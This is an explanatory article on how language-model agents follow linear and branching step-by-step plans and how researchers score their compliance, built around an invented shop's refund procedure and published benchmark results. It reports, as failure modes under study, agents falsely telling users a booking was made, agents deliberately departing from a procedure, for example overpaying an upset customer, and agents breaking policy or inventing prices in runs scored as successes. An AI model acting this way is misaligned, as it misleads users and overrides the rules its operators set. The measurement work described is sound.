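# Giving language-model agents step-by-step plans: linear and branching workflows, and how reliably models follow them

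## What it takes to carry out a written plan

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes actions to complete a task. The model can decide what to do itself, or someone can give it a written plan that sets out the steps and their order. Companies and programmers write such plans for work like handling refunds, booking appointments and repairing software. A linear plan has one fixed order of steps, while a branching plan contains conditions, so the next step depends on what the agent finds. Agents make mistakes with both kinds, such as skipping steps, changing the order or taking the wrong branch. Sometimes they still complete the task, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

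### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot search a database or move money, so developers connect it to tools, ordinary functions in a computer program, and describe each tool and its parameters to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the function's name and a value for each parameter. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result, called an observation, to the conversation. Then it calls the model again, and the model either makes another tool call or replies to the user. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* therefore defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop usually ends when the model answers without a tool call, an error occurs or the run reaches a maximum number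 of turns.

OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents*, a tutorial for programmers, implements the whole agent loop in a few dozen lines of code. The plan sits in the system message, a block of text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. Each time the program calls the model, it sends that message again, followed by everything that has happened since. Nothing else carries over between calls, so there is no separate record of the current step or the finished ones unless someone adds it.

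All this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount the model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). During a run, the plan stays the same length while the rest of the text grows. Models recall information less accurately from a long context than from a short one, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind these models, in which every token can relate to every other. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones, so models have had less training on long texts. The decline is gradual and milder in some models, but Anthropic reports it for all of them.

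### Where written plans come from

Organisations wrote step-by-step plans for people long before anyone wrote them for models. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines a standard operating procedure (SOP) as written instructions for "a routine or repetitive activity followed by an organization". It asks for enough detail that someone with limited experience can do the work unsupervised, and warns that even the best SOPs fail if people don't follow them. UC ANR's *SOP Format Choices and Criteria* (2012), a small table that the University of California's farm advisers took from a guide for dairy farms, covers the choice between linear and branching forms. It recommends simple steps for a short procedure with few decisions, and a flow chart for a procedure with many decisions, however few the steps.

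Many AI agents have a planner, which writes the plan, and an executor, which carries it out. The two may be the same model, or a large model may plan while a small, cheap one executes. *PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner writes two steps: go to the contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor turns each step into clicks. The roles are split because a single model that has to keep the strategy in mind while managing every click often loses sight of the goal.

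The split also has a weakness, because the planner writes the plan before the executor has any results, and the executor may continue to the next step even after a search finds nothing. Erdogan and colleagues therefore have the planner write a new plan after every step. This suits web searches better than refunds that a company wants handled by the same rules every time. Such a company will usually want a person to write or approve the plan, and will want the plan not to change.

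The "routines" in OpenAI's tutorial, which the company's *Agents* index page lists under 10 October 2024, combine the two traditions. A routine is a list of instructions in ordinary language, together with the tools needed to complete them. The tutorial's customer-service example is a branching plan: ask about the problem, propose a fix, offer a refund only if the customer is still unhappy, and pay if the customer accepts. OpenAI wrote that models handle such conditions "quite robustly" in small and medium-sized routines and may start to struggle as a routine grows, but gave no measurements. *Routine* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adopted the name for a stricter format, which raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's tool calls on one company's tasks from 41.1% to 96.3%. Programmers now also keep plans in files. OpenAI's instructions for modernising old code with its coding agent, Codex, begin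 by creating two such files, AGENTS.md and PLANS.md.

### A refund, written two ways

Take an invented shop whose agent has four tools: `find_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` and `close_ticket`. As a linear plan, its refund procedure could look like this:

1. Ask the customer for the order number.
2. Look up the order with `find_order`.
3. Refund the full price with `issue_refund`.
4. Email a receipt with `send_email`.
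5. Close the ticket with `close_ticket`.

Each numbered line is a step, here either a question to the customer or a single tool call. The shop would soon regret this plan, since anyone with an order number gets their money back. A more realistic version has branches:

1. Ask the customer for the order number.
2. Look up the order with `find_order`. If no order matches, go back to step 1.
3. Compare the delivery date with today's date.
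   - 3a. If the order arrived within the last 30 days, ask whether the package is still sealed.
     - If it is sealed, refund the full price with `issue_refund`.
     - If it is open, refund 80% of the price with `issue_refund`.
   - 3b. If the order arrived more than 30 days ago, explain that the refund period is over and go to step 5.
4. Email a receipt with `send_email`.
5. Close the ticket with `close_ticket`.

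The test after each "if" is a condition, and the steps that depend on one outcome of the test make up a branch. Choosing the branch that fits the facts is branch selection. Branch 3a is an example of nesting, because it contains a further condition, about the seal, that matters only for orders that have passed the date test. The instructions to go back to step 1 and on to step 5 are jumps. The plan is only a few lines longer than the linear one, but a customer can now get back all of the money, most of it or none.

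Researchers often draw such a plan as a graph. *FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines a workflow as a directed acyclic graph, with a node for each action and an arrow wherever one action must come before another. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start, so strictly speaking the graph can't include the return from step 2 to step 1. But the paper's own example, a hospital appointment, has a loop in which the agent keeps asking for a hospital and department until both are valid.

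### What each step demands

Shi and colleagues write the agent's choice at turn t as a_t ← M(H_{t−1}, G). The model M picks an action a_t on the basis of the history H_{t−1}, meaning everything done and observed so far, and the plan G. That one arrow covers a good deal of work. Suppose that today is 5 December, that a $45 order arrived on 20 November, and that the customer has just replied, "I opened it but never used it." The executor now has to do the following:

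1. Find its place in the plan. The history contains a successful lookup and a question about the seal, but no payment, so the agent is partway through branch 3a. The model has to infer this from the conversation. Zeng and colleagues make it easier by giving each step in a branch a label with the number of the main step, the branch and the position within it.
2. Read the last observation. Here it is the customer's reply. At other points it is the output of a tool, which may be an error message or an empty result.
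3. Test the condition, if there is one. An opened, unused item counts as open. The earlier test of the date took a subtraction, and it also took today's date, which the model has only if someone supplied it.
4. Pick the next step, which is the 80% refund. After that comes step 4, even though the next line on the page is 3b.
5. Choose the tool and fill in its parameters. `issue_refund` needs the right order, which the agent found in step 2, and an amount, which is $36.

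A linear plan has no conditions to test, and the next step is always the next line. The agent can find its place by counting the steps it has finished, at least until the customer goes back and names a different order. It still has to read each observation, because a lookup can fail and later steps need the results of earlier ones. It also has to choose the right tool and parameters. Either kind of plan can make the tool easier to choose by naming it in the step, as both refund plans do.

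Splitting a branching plan into linear ones doesn't remove the need to make its decisions. The shop could write separate linear procedures for a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal, but the choice among them depends on the delivery date and the state of the package, which the agent learns only after it has started. Linear plans suit work in which every case gets the same treatment or someone can sort the cases beforehand.

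### A plan in a prompt is advice

Nothing in the loop forces the model to follow the plan, which is only part of the text the model uses to produce each action. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory". They examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software faults. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, fix it, and check the fix. Of the four models in the study, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to skip the reproduction, and only Devstral-small did it consistently. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan becomes less prominent as the history grows. Consistent with this, success rates rose when they put the plan back into the context every five steps. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the study is better evidence that models can depart from a plan in their prompt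 than of how often today's best models do.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary software projects. They checked 6,541 sets of changes that coding agents had made in 268 projects with written instructions for agents. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others practically never. The instruction files mostly hold standing rules and project information, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agents keep steps in order.

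OpenAI counts "soft" adherence to a plan as a benefit because the model can steer a conversation out of a dead end that the plan's author didn't foresee. But Shi and colleagues point out that the same freedom allows an agent to tell a patient that an appointment is booked when it isn't. Developers who can't accept that risk can keep the plan in a program that blocks any step taken out of order.

### Three ways to fail

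A run can go wrong because the plan was bad, because the agent carried out a good plan badly, or because the agent knowingly set a good plan aside. The branching refund plan has at least two faults. An order still in the post fits neither 3a nor 3b, so an agent that follows the plan exactly has no next step. And if a customer keeps giving a wrong order number, the agent will repeat steps 1 and 2 until the run reaches its maximum number of turns. Following the plan more closely would not help in either case. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan, missing the reproduction or the final check, gave worse results overall than no plan.

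An agent executes a plan badly when it counts 32 days as 28, refunds $45 where the plan calls for $36, or closes the ticket without sending the receipt. It sets the plan aside when it recognizes that a step applies but does something else, such as refunding the full price of an opened item because the customer is upset.

Safety regulators sort human failures in much the same way. Britain's workplace regulator, HSE, distinguishes slips and lapses, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step, from mistakes, in which people do the wrong thing believing it is right. It separates both from violations, which are deliberate departures from a procedure, usually well-meant and often made to get the job done faster. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, places mistakes in the planning of a task and slips in its execution. The match with agents is imperfect,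 because NOPSEMA is describing planning errors by the people doing the work, while an agent may get its plan from someone else. According to NOPSEMA, people at their most reliable make about one error in every 100 steps of routine work with a procedure, and about one in ten in complex, non-routine work.

It is hard to tell whether an agent forgot a step or rejected it, because both leave the same gap in the record of its actions. The pattern of the gaps can help. In the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Losing track of the plan would probably produce the opposite pattern, since hard problems tend to lead to longer runs. It seems more likely that the model judged the step not worth doing, or that training gave it a habit with the same effect.

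## How to check whether an agent followed its plan

A run leaves a record, known as a trace or trajectory, of every message, tool call and result. Checking plan compliance means comparing that record with the plan. Many tests of agents check only the final result, which can be correct even when the agent didn't follow the plan. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $36 for the opened $45 item without looking at the delivery date. The amount is correct because this order was delivered recently enough to qualify, but the agent would have refunded the same amount if it had been delivered last spring.

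*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, scores runs mainly by their outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had scored as successes and found violations, such as an action against company policy or an invented price, in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58% when runs also had to be free of violations. Some violations were conversational faults, such as leaving a question unanswered, so these figures somewhat overstate how often agents broke the procedure itself.

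*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested step order more directly, using artificial procedures built from arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the order of its tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much better compliance score, 0.874 out of 1, but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of runs. An agent can also take every step of a sound plan in order and still fail, for instance by typing $63 instead of $36.

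### Single calls and whole runs

The most lenient common measure is per-call accuracy, the share of individual tool calls that the model gets right when it is given the correct earlier steps. Testers show the model a correct run up to some point and compare its next call with the correct one. The call counts as right if its format is valid and it uses the correct tool and parameters. GPT-4o's 96.3% on one company's tasks, with a routine to follow, is a per-call accuracy. Testers don't have to run the tools, and they can see which step causes trouble. But the model starts each step with a correct history, so the test doesn't show how it handles its own mistakes. In a real run, a wrong order number in step 2 can make all the later steps wrong.

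Whole-run success is the share of complete runs in which every required step was right. A simple formula connects it to per-call accuracy. Suppose that each step is right with probability p and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

whole-run success = pⁿ, for a plan of n steps.

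If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes a 20-step plan without an error 67% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A three-point difference that looks minor in a table of per-call scores therefore eliminates nearly half of the error-free runs. These figures are rough because pⁿ assumes independent steps, and real steps rarely are. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also found a decline with length, with agents keeping less of the structure of their declared plans as the plans got longer.

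### Scoring the path

With a branching plan, the tester must first work out the right path for each test case. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FloCA*, did this for agents that lead a simulated user through a flowchart, and scored the agents' paths in three ways:

- Starting node: did the agent begin in the right place? This isn't always the top of the chart, because the user's opening message may already answer the first question.
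- End node: did the agent finish in the right place?
- Path coverage: did the agent visit every node on the right path, in the right order? Extra nodes in between don't count against it.

Zou and colleagues justify path coverage with the example of a passport application, which is invalid if the photo or signature is missing, even if the applicant reaches the last step. The end-node score works even less well for the refund plan. Every branch ends at step 5, closing the ticket, so an agent that turned away every customer would score 100%. Path coverage would catch that agent, but it would miss a double payment. An agent that pays out $45 and then another $36 for the same opened item still visits every required node in order. A shop would want to require an exact match or add a rule against paying twice.

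The choice of measure affects the results. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, after further training on flowcharts of the same type. It reached the right end node in 92.6% of conversations but covered the right path in only 75.4%, so in about one conversation in six it reached the right end node by a wrong path. None of its paths consisted of the right path plus extra nodes, so path coverage's tolerance of extra nodes did not raise the score. In 22.7% of conversations, the model's path overlapped only partly with the right one, which usually means it took a wrong turn. In another 2.0%, it only left nodes out.

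On a different set of flowcharts, Claude Opus 4.1 had a far larger gap when it used a retrieval system, which searches for relevant material. It scored 87.2% for the end node but 6.6% for path coverage. When it was given the flowchart directly as text, it scored 83.4% and 80.1%. Retrieval would therefore appear to help if only the end-node scores were compared, even though path coverage was much lower with it.

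### Running the same case again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can handle a case correctly in one run and fail the identical case in the next. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The similarly named but older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt, but not for tasks like issuing refunds, where a shop can't repeat the action and keep only the best result.

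To estimate either measure, run a task m times and count the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failures. If 8 runs out of 10 succeed, there are 120 groups of three and 56 of them contain no failures, so pass^3 is 0.47. Pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and every group of three therefore includes at least one success. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The shop would have to reset its order database after every run, or the second attempt would find an order that the agent has already refunded.

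Raising the average success rate to the power k gives pass^k without repeated runs only if the runs are independent and every task is equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is at least as high as this estimate. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has an average success rate of 0.5. The estimate for three runs is 0.125, but the true pass^3 is 0.5. This agent needs help with particular tasks, whereas one that fails at random needs a check on every run.

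Wherever researchers have tried it, requiring an agent to succeed in every repeated run has lowered scores considerably. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks in *τ-bench* in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when they had to solve a task in all three runs (pass^3) than when one success in three was enough (pass@3). The problem persists in recent models. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on industrial data analyses in which a failed check should make the agent stop or change course. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across the models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. On the 18 tasks that called for a different route, 11 of the 13 models had a pass^3 of zero.

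Most of these figures count successful outcomes, and they fall further when the agent must also follow the proper procedure. GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks dropped from 58% to 24% when Cao and colleagues disqualified runs with violations. An agent can also succeed on every run but take a different route each time, which makes its compliance harder to audit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of trajectories separately from that of outcomes, comparing how often an agent takes each action and in what order.

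### A score for plan compliance

All-or-nothing measures don't distinguish a run with one slip from a run that ignored the plan. Liu and colleagues devised a graded score for their study of coding agents. They first assign each action to a phase: navigation (finding the code), reproduction, patch or validation. Writing and running a new test counts as reproduction before the agent first edits the application code and as validation afterwards. Actions that fit none of the four go into phases outside the plan. Three numbers follow:

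- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right relative order.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 when the agent does something the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

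plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Order takes the most work to compute. In one of the paper's examples, the plan's four phases (navigation, reproduction, patch and validation) first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. If the agent had followed the planned order, these numbers would only rise. The longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting numbers (the longest increasing subsequence) has three numbers, such as 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases are in order and the score is 3/4. In another example, the agent goes straight from navigation to the patch and submits it, skipping both rounds of testing. Only two of the four phases are present, and those two are in order, so the order score is 2/4.

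| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Plan compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phases, in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All phases, reproduction before navigation | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reproduction and validation skipped | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Navigation only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.63 is high for an agent that left out half of the plan, including every test. The agent scores 1 on fidelity because it did nothing extra, and taking the cube root raises the product of the three parts from 0.25 to 0.63. The same formula would still give 0.40 to an agent that read some files and gave up. It's better to report the three parts separately, or at least not to read 0.63 as "63% of the plan".

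The score also ignores parameters, so a $45 refund would count as the refund step even if the plan calls for $36. It assumes a single expected sequence, so for a branching plan the tester has to identify the correct path first and score the run against that. Otherwise, the agent will lose points for every branch it correctly skipped. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal rather than something to maximize, since an agent may have good reason to adapt a plan.

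### Rules or a model as judge

One way to decide whether an agent met each requirement is to write rules that a program can check against the trace. Liu and colleagues used rules to sort actions into phases. Two of them also labelled 320 actions by hand, and the agreement among both people and the program was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Companies have long checked their event logs against workflow models in a similar way.

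Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before or after what. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the broken rules divided by the total weight. For the shop, four rules of equal weight might be:

1. A successful `find_order` comes before any `issue_refund`.
2. The agent calls `issue_refund` at most once.
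3. A `send_email` follows every `issue_refund`.
4. The agent calls `close_ticket` exactly once.

An agent that forgets the receipt breaks rule 3 and scores 0.75. An agent that does nothing also scores 0.75, because it never issues a refund and so can't break the first three rules. Elkoussy and Perez found the same problem with a rule that everything named in an answer must appear in some tool's output. A refusal to answer passes because it names nothing. The overall score also depends on the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 15.3% on sequence but 0.735 on overall compliance, since it mostly made the right calls the right number of times.

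Rules give the same result every time and take little compute, but an expert has to write them, and they are poor at checking things like whether the agent explained the refund period correctly. For such checks, researchers often use a language model as a judge, which reads the plan and the trace and gives a score. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (goal, plan, action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of these judges on Claude Sonnet 4. One judge scores only plan adherence, while others score the quality of the plan or whether the agent reached the user's goal, so an agent that faithfully follows a bad plan can still score well on adherence.

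The plan-adherence judge agreed well with a human scorer on 59 test runs. Both scored each run from 0 to 3. Their scores were within one point of each other in 98.3% of runs, and they matched in 86.4% after the researchers merged the middle scores. The average match across all six judges was lower, at 73.1%. Liu and colleagues object that model judges are expensive and potentially unstable. When the plan-adherence judge scored the same runs five times, it was fairly stable, with an agreement of 0.827 (1 is perfect). Splitting the work among judges also helped. Together they caught 95% of the errors that people had marked, while a single all-purpose judge caught about 54%.

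Identifying individual errors was harder. The plan-adherence judge found 89% of the plan-adherence errors that humans had marked, but only 52% of the errors it reported were on the human list. Jia and colleagues noticed that the list was incomplete, so the share of reported errors that were real is probably higher than 52%. Even so, a single error reported by this judge is a reason to check the trace but doesn't prove that the agent broke the plan.

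Other comparisons are less favourable to model judges. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as the check on file reading, but struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires keeping track of every action in a long log. In *DMAIC-Bench*, three model judges agreed only moderately with human experts and disagreed with one another. The benchmark's rules were also a poor substitute for the experts, because they counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent's report left the result out. In a sample of decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, it did so 17% of the time according to the rules and 50% according to the experts, who read the reports. A shop would similarly have to decide whether it counts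 as an error when an agent prepares a forbidden refund but never sends it.

Raw agreement can also mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Elkoussy and Perez compared their rule about tool outputs with a model judge, and the two agreed on 77.6% of answers. But the rule passed only 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would agree about 75% of the time even if each passed answers at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance.

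Cao and colleagues also used a model judge to count violations. The judge was GPT-5, one of the agents they were testing. Human reviewers confirmed 89.3% of its assessments in a random sample of 150. They also read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as improper successes, and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them. This second review couldn't find violations that GPT-5 had missed, because that requires reading runs that the judge passed.

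## The same task with and without branches

Branching procedures tend to be longer than linear ones and to involve more tools, so a model's lower score on them doesn't show that the branches are the cause. In July 2025, Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same tasks with no plan, with a linear plan and with a branching plan. Nobody appears to have published a more direct comparison since.

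### Seven procedures, three with branches

The tasks came from a company with more than 8,000 employees, whose human-resources staff ask an agent about people and departments. Zeng and colleagues wrote a routine by hand for each of seven kinds of request. Each routine has four to seven tool calls, and each call takes one to three parameters. The order is fixed because later calls need the results of earlier ones. The agent chooses from 25 tools.

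Three of the seven routines have branches. Steps inside a branch carry labels of the form x-n_i, meaning the i-th step in the n-th branch of step x. In this notation, a simplified refund plan for the invented shop would look like this:

- Step 1. Find the order: look up the order, use the `find_order` tool.
- Step 2. Check the delivery date (branch).
- Step 2-1_1. If the order arrived within the last 30 days, refund the price, use the `issue_refund` tool.
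- Step 2-1_2. Email a receipt, use the `send_email` tool.
- Step 2-2_1. If the order arrived more than 30 days ago, explain by email that the refund period is over, use the `send_email` tool.
- Step 3. Close the ticket, use the `close_ticket` tool, and end the workflow.

The labels show that step 2-1_2 leads to step 3, not to 2-2_1. Every step names exactly one tool, except the step that introduces a branch.

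To make the linear version, the researchers split each branching routine into its paths. The shop's plan would become a four-call plan for recent orders and a three-call plan for late ones. The three branching routines must have had two paths each, because they became six linear routines, which brought the total to ten.

The test had 200 requests, which took 1,148 tool calls to answer, an average of 5.74 per request. The researchers scored each call separately, giving the model the correct earlier steps. When they gave a model a routine, they also instructed it in the prompt to follow the routine strictly, make one call at a time and judge each branch by its condition.

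### What the branches cost

The table gives per-call accuracy for the eight models that had no extra training for this work. The last column is the branching score minus the linear score.

| Model | No plan | Linear plan | Branching plan | Effect of branches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.1% | 58.5% | 52.7% | −5.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 43.5% | 98.3% | 99.0% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 97.0% | 96.3% | −0.7 |
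| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.9% | 98.0% | 99.3% | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9% | 56.3% | 49.7% | −6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.4% | 79.2% | 79.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.6% | 83.6% | 83.3% | −0.3 |

Having a plan made far more difference than whether it had branches. Even the branching plan raised scores by 31 to 60 points over no plan, while adding branches never lowered them by more than 6.6 points. However, the test put models without a plan at a disadvantage, because it counted a call as correct only if it matched the company's procedure. A model can't guess that procedure from a list of tools, and it got no credit for reaching the answer another way. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling the model which procedure the company wants.

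Written procedures also help, though less, on tasks where the agent can succeed by any method that works. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that branches made little difference to the strongest models and hurt average models more. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't fit the models that the researchers hadn't trained further. Among these, the models in the middle of the table, with scores around 80%, lost at most 0.3 points, and only the two weakest lost much. The conclusion better describes the eight models that the researchers had trained further, all of which scored lower with branches, by 0.6 to 6.5 points.

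GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with branches, by about 8 and 15 calls out of 1,148, but this is weak evidence that branches help. More than half of Claude's gain is unrelated to choosing a path, because 0.8% of its calls in the linear test had an invalid format and none did in the branching test. The two weakest models lost more, about 67 and 76 calls, almost entirely by choosing the wrong tool. Either taking the wrong branch or losing track of the current step in a more complicated plan could cause that error.

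### What the scores hide

About one in ten of the 1,148 calls involved a branch, if the 200 requests were spread evenly over the ten linear routines. In that case, 120 requests belonged to a procedure with a branch, and each of those required one choice between two paths. A model that chose at random at every branch and did everything else perfectly would get about 60 calls wrong and still score about 95%.

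The difference between the linear and branching scores is more informative than either score alone. GPT-4o made about 8 more errors with branches. If all of them came from taking the wrong branch, it chose wrongly at about 7% of the 120 branches. Guessing at every branch would add at most about 60 wrong calls, but the weakest models added more than that, so the conditions probably confused them at other steps too. These are rough estimates, since the true mix of requests may have been less even.

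Supplying the correct history also limits how much a wrong branch can lower the score. Suppose the shop's agent refunds an order that arrived 40 days ago. This counts as one wrong call here. In the next test, the agent sees a history in which it instead explained that the refund period was over, and it only has to close the ticket. In a live run, the agent would have paid out the money and would probably go on to email a receipt.

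A third limitation is that the answers used for scoring came from a model following the same routines. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce example runs for training and generated the test runs the same way. If that model misread a condition, a model that read it correctly would be marked wrong. This doesn't seem to have favored GPT-4o, since GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both matched the answers more often. But errors in the answers may explain some of the last few points between the models' scores and 100%.

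Raising the per-call scores to the power 5.74 gives rough whole-run figures, if errors are independent:

- GPT-4o's 96.3% with branches becomes about 80%, and its 97.0% without them about 84%.
- Qwen3-14B's 83.3% becomes about 35%.
- GPT-3.5-Turbo's 52.7% becomes less than 3%.

Even if errors aren't independent, GPT-4o's share of error-free runs must be between 79% and about 96%. It got about 42 calls wrong, and the share is lowest if each error fell in a different run and highest if the errors were packed into as few runs as possible. Qwen3-14B got about 192 calls wrong, so its share could be anywhere from 4% to 83%, which makes its 35% much less certain.

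### Who picks the linear plan?

The linear scores have a hidden advantage because the researchers had already chosen the right plan for each request. A company with several linear plans has to make that choice itself. GPT-4o's estimated whole-run success was 84% with the right linear plan and 80% with the branching plan, so the company would have to pick the right linear plan about 96% of the time to do at least as well as with the branching plan.

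The shop's order database contains the delivery date, so an ordinary program could look it up and give the agent the plan for either recent or late orders. The program would make the comparison correctly every time, and the agent would never see the instructions for the other case. But only the customer knows whether the package is open. The shop could ask on its refund form, before the agent starts. Otherwise, the agent needs a condition in its plan, or it has to stop partway and get a new plan.

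Splitting also becomes impractical as conditions accumulate, because each path needs its own linear plan. A plan with one two-way condition has two paths, but a plan with ten in a row has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The insurance-claims flowchart in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) has 55 nodes and only six main decision points, but it still has hundreds of paths. Many of those paths share steps, so changing the wording of one step would mean editing every linear plan that contains it.

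A company can combine the two approaches by sorting cases by the facts it already has and leaving the remaining conditions in the plan. The shop would then use one short plan for late orders and another, with a single branch for the seal, for recent orders.

### When the model has to choose

The company could also put several plans in the prompt and let the model decide which one applies. Zeng and colleagues tested this with two, three and five routines, only one of which was right for the request. They gave each routine a name and a description of its purpose, and shuffled the order of the routines. The first column shows the baseline score, when the prompt contained only the correct routine, including its branches.

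| Model | 1 plan | 2 plans | 3 plans | 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 76.6% | 80.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 63.2% | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.3% | 66.0% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.1% | 55.8% | 60.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.7% | 53.6% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 54.4% |

Adding one unnecessary plan to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 20 points, far more than the branches did. By the same rough conversion as before, its whole-run success would fall from about 80% to 22%. Strangely, adding more unnecessary plans did less harm. With five plans in the prompt, GPT-4o's score was back up to 88.6%, and the two weakest models did better than with the right plan alone.

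The researchers guess that a model given two or three plans tries to combine their steps, while a model given five picks one. They suggest that the weakest models benefited because some steps appear in several routines, and the repetition drew attention to them. The scores don't test either explanation. That would require checking whether the wrong calls came from another plan.

The prompt may have contributed to the drop. The published version instructs the model to follow "the routines" strictly and not to skip any steps, but doesn't instruct it to choose one. If the researchers used the same wording in this test, the prompt could reasonably be read as an instruction to carry out both routines when there were two. That reading is less plausible with five. A line such as "exactly one of these plans applies" might have reduced the drop.

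More recent evidence suggests that models don't always blend competing instructions. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) gave a model two skills for the same job, with compatible rules. In the main example, the model followed all six rules of one skill and none of the other's except the one they shared, regardless of which skill it loaded first. With both skills merged into one file, the same model followed the rules of both. This isn't a direct test of the guess about routines, because the skills covered jobs like writing descriptions of code changes, and both applied. But it supports putting everything that applies to a case in one plan.

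The experiment with several routines also differs from choosing between linear versions of one procedure. Its wrong plans came from other tasks, so a model could rule them out by reading their descriptions. The shop's two refund plans would have almost the same description, and the right choice would depend on a date, so the experiment can't show how often a model would pick the wrong refund plan.

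*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that problem with newer models. In one of its tests, a model searches a collection of skills and selects the ones that a task needs. A perfect selection score is 1, and the score falls if the model misses a needed skill or picks a wrong one. With 50 unrelated skills in the collection, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.87. With 50 closely similar skills, they scored 0.59 and 0.71. Linear plans that differ in a single condition are about as similar as two procedures can be, so splitting a branching plan into linear ones could give the model the hardest kind of choice.

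The same researchers also tested agents on whole tasks, chosen because agents could rarely complete them without the right skill. Adding two unrelated skills and three similar ones to the correct skills lowered Opus 4.7's success rate from 88% to 80%, and GPT-5.5's from 80% to 76%. GPT-4o's drop in the routine experiment was much larger, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because that experiment scored single calls and put every routine in the prompt, while the newer agents could open skills as needed.

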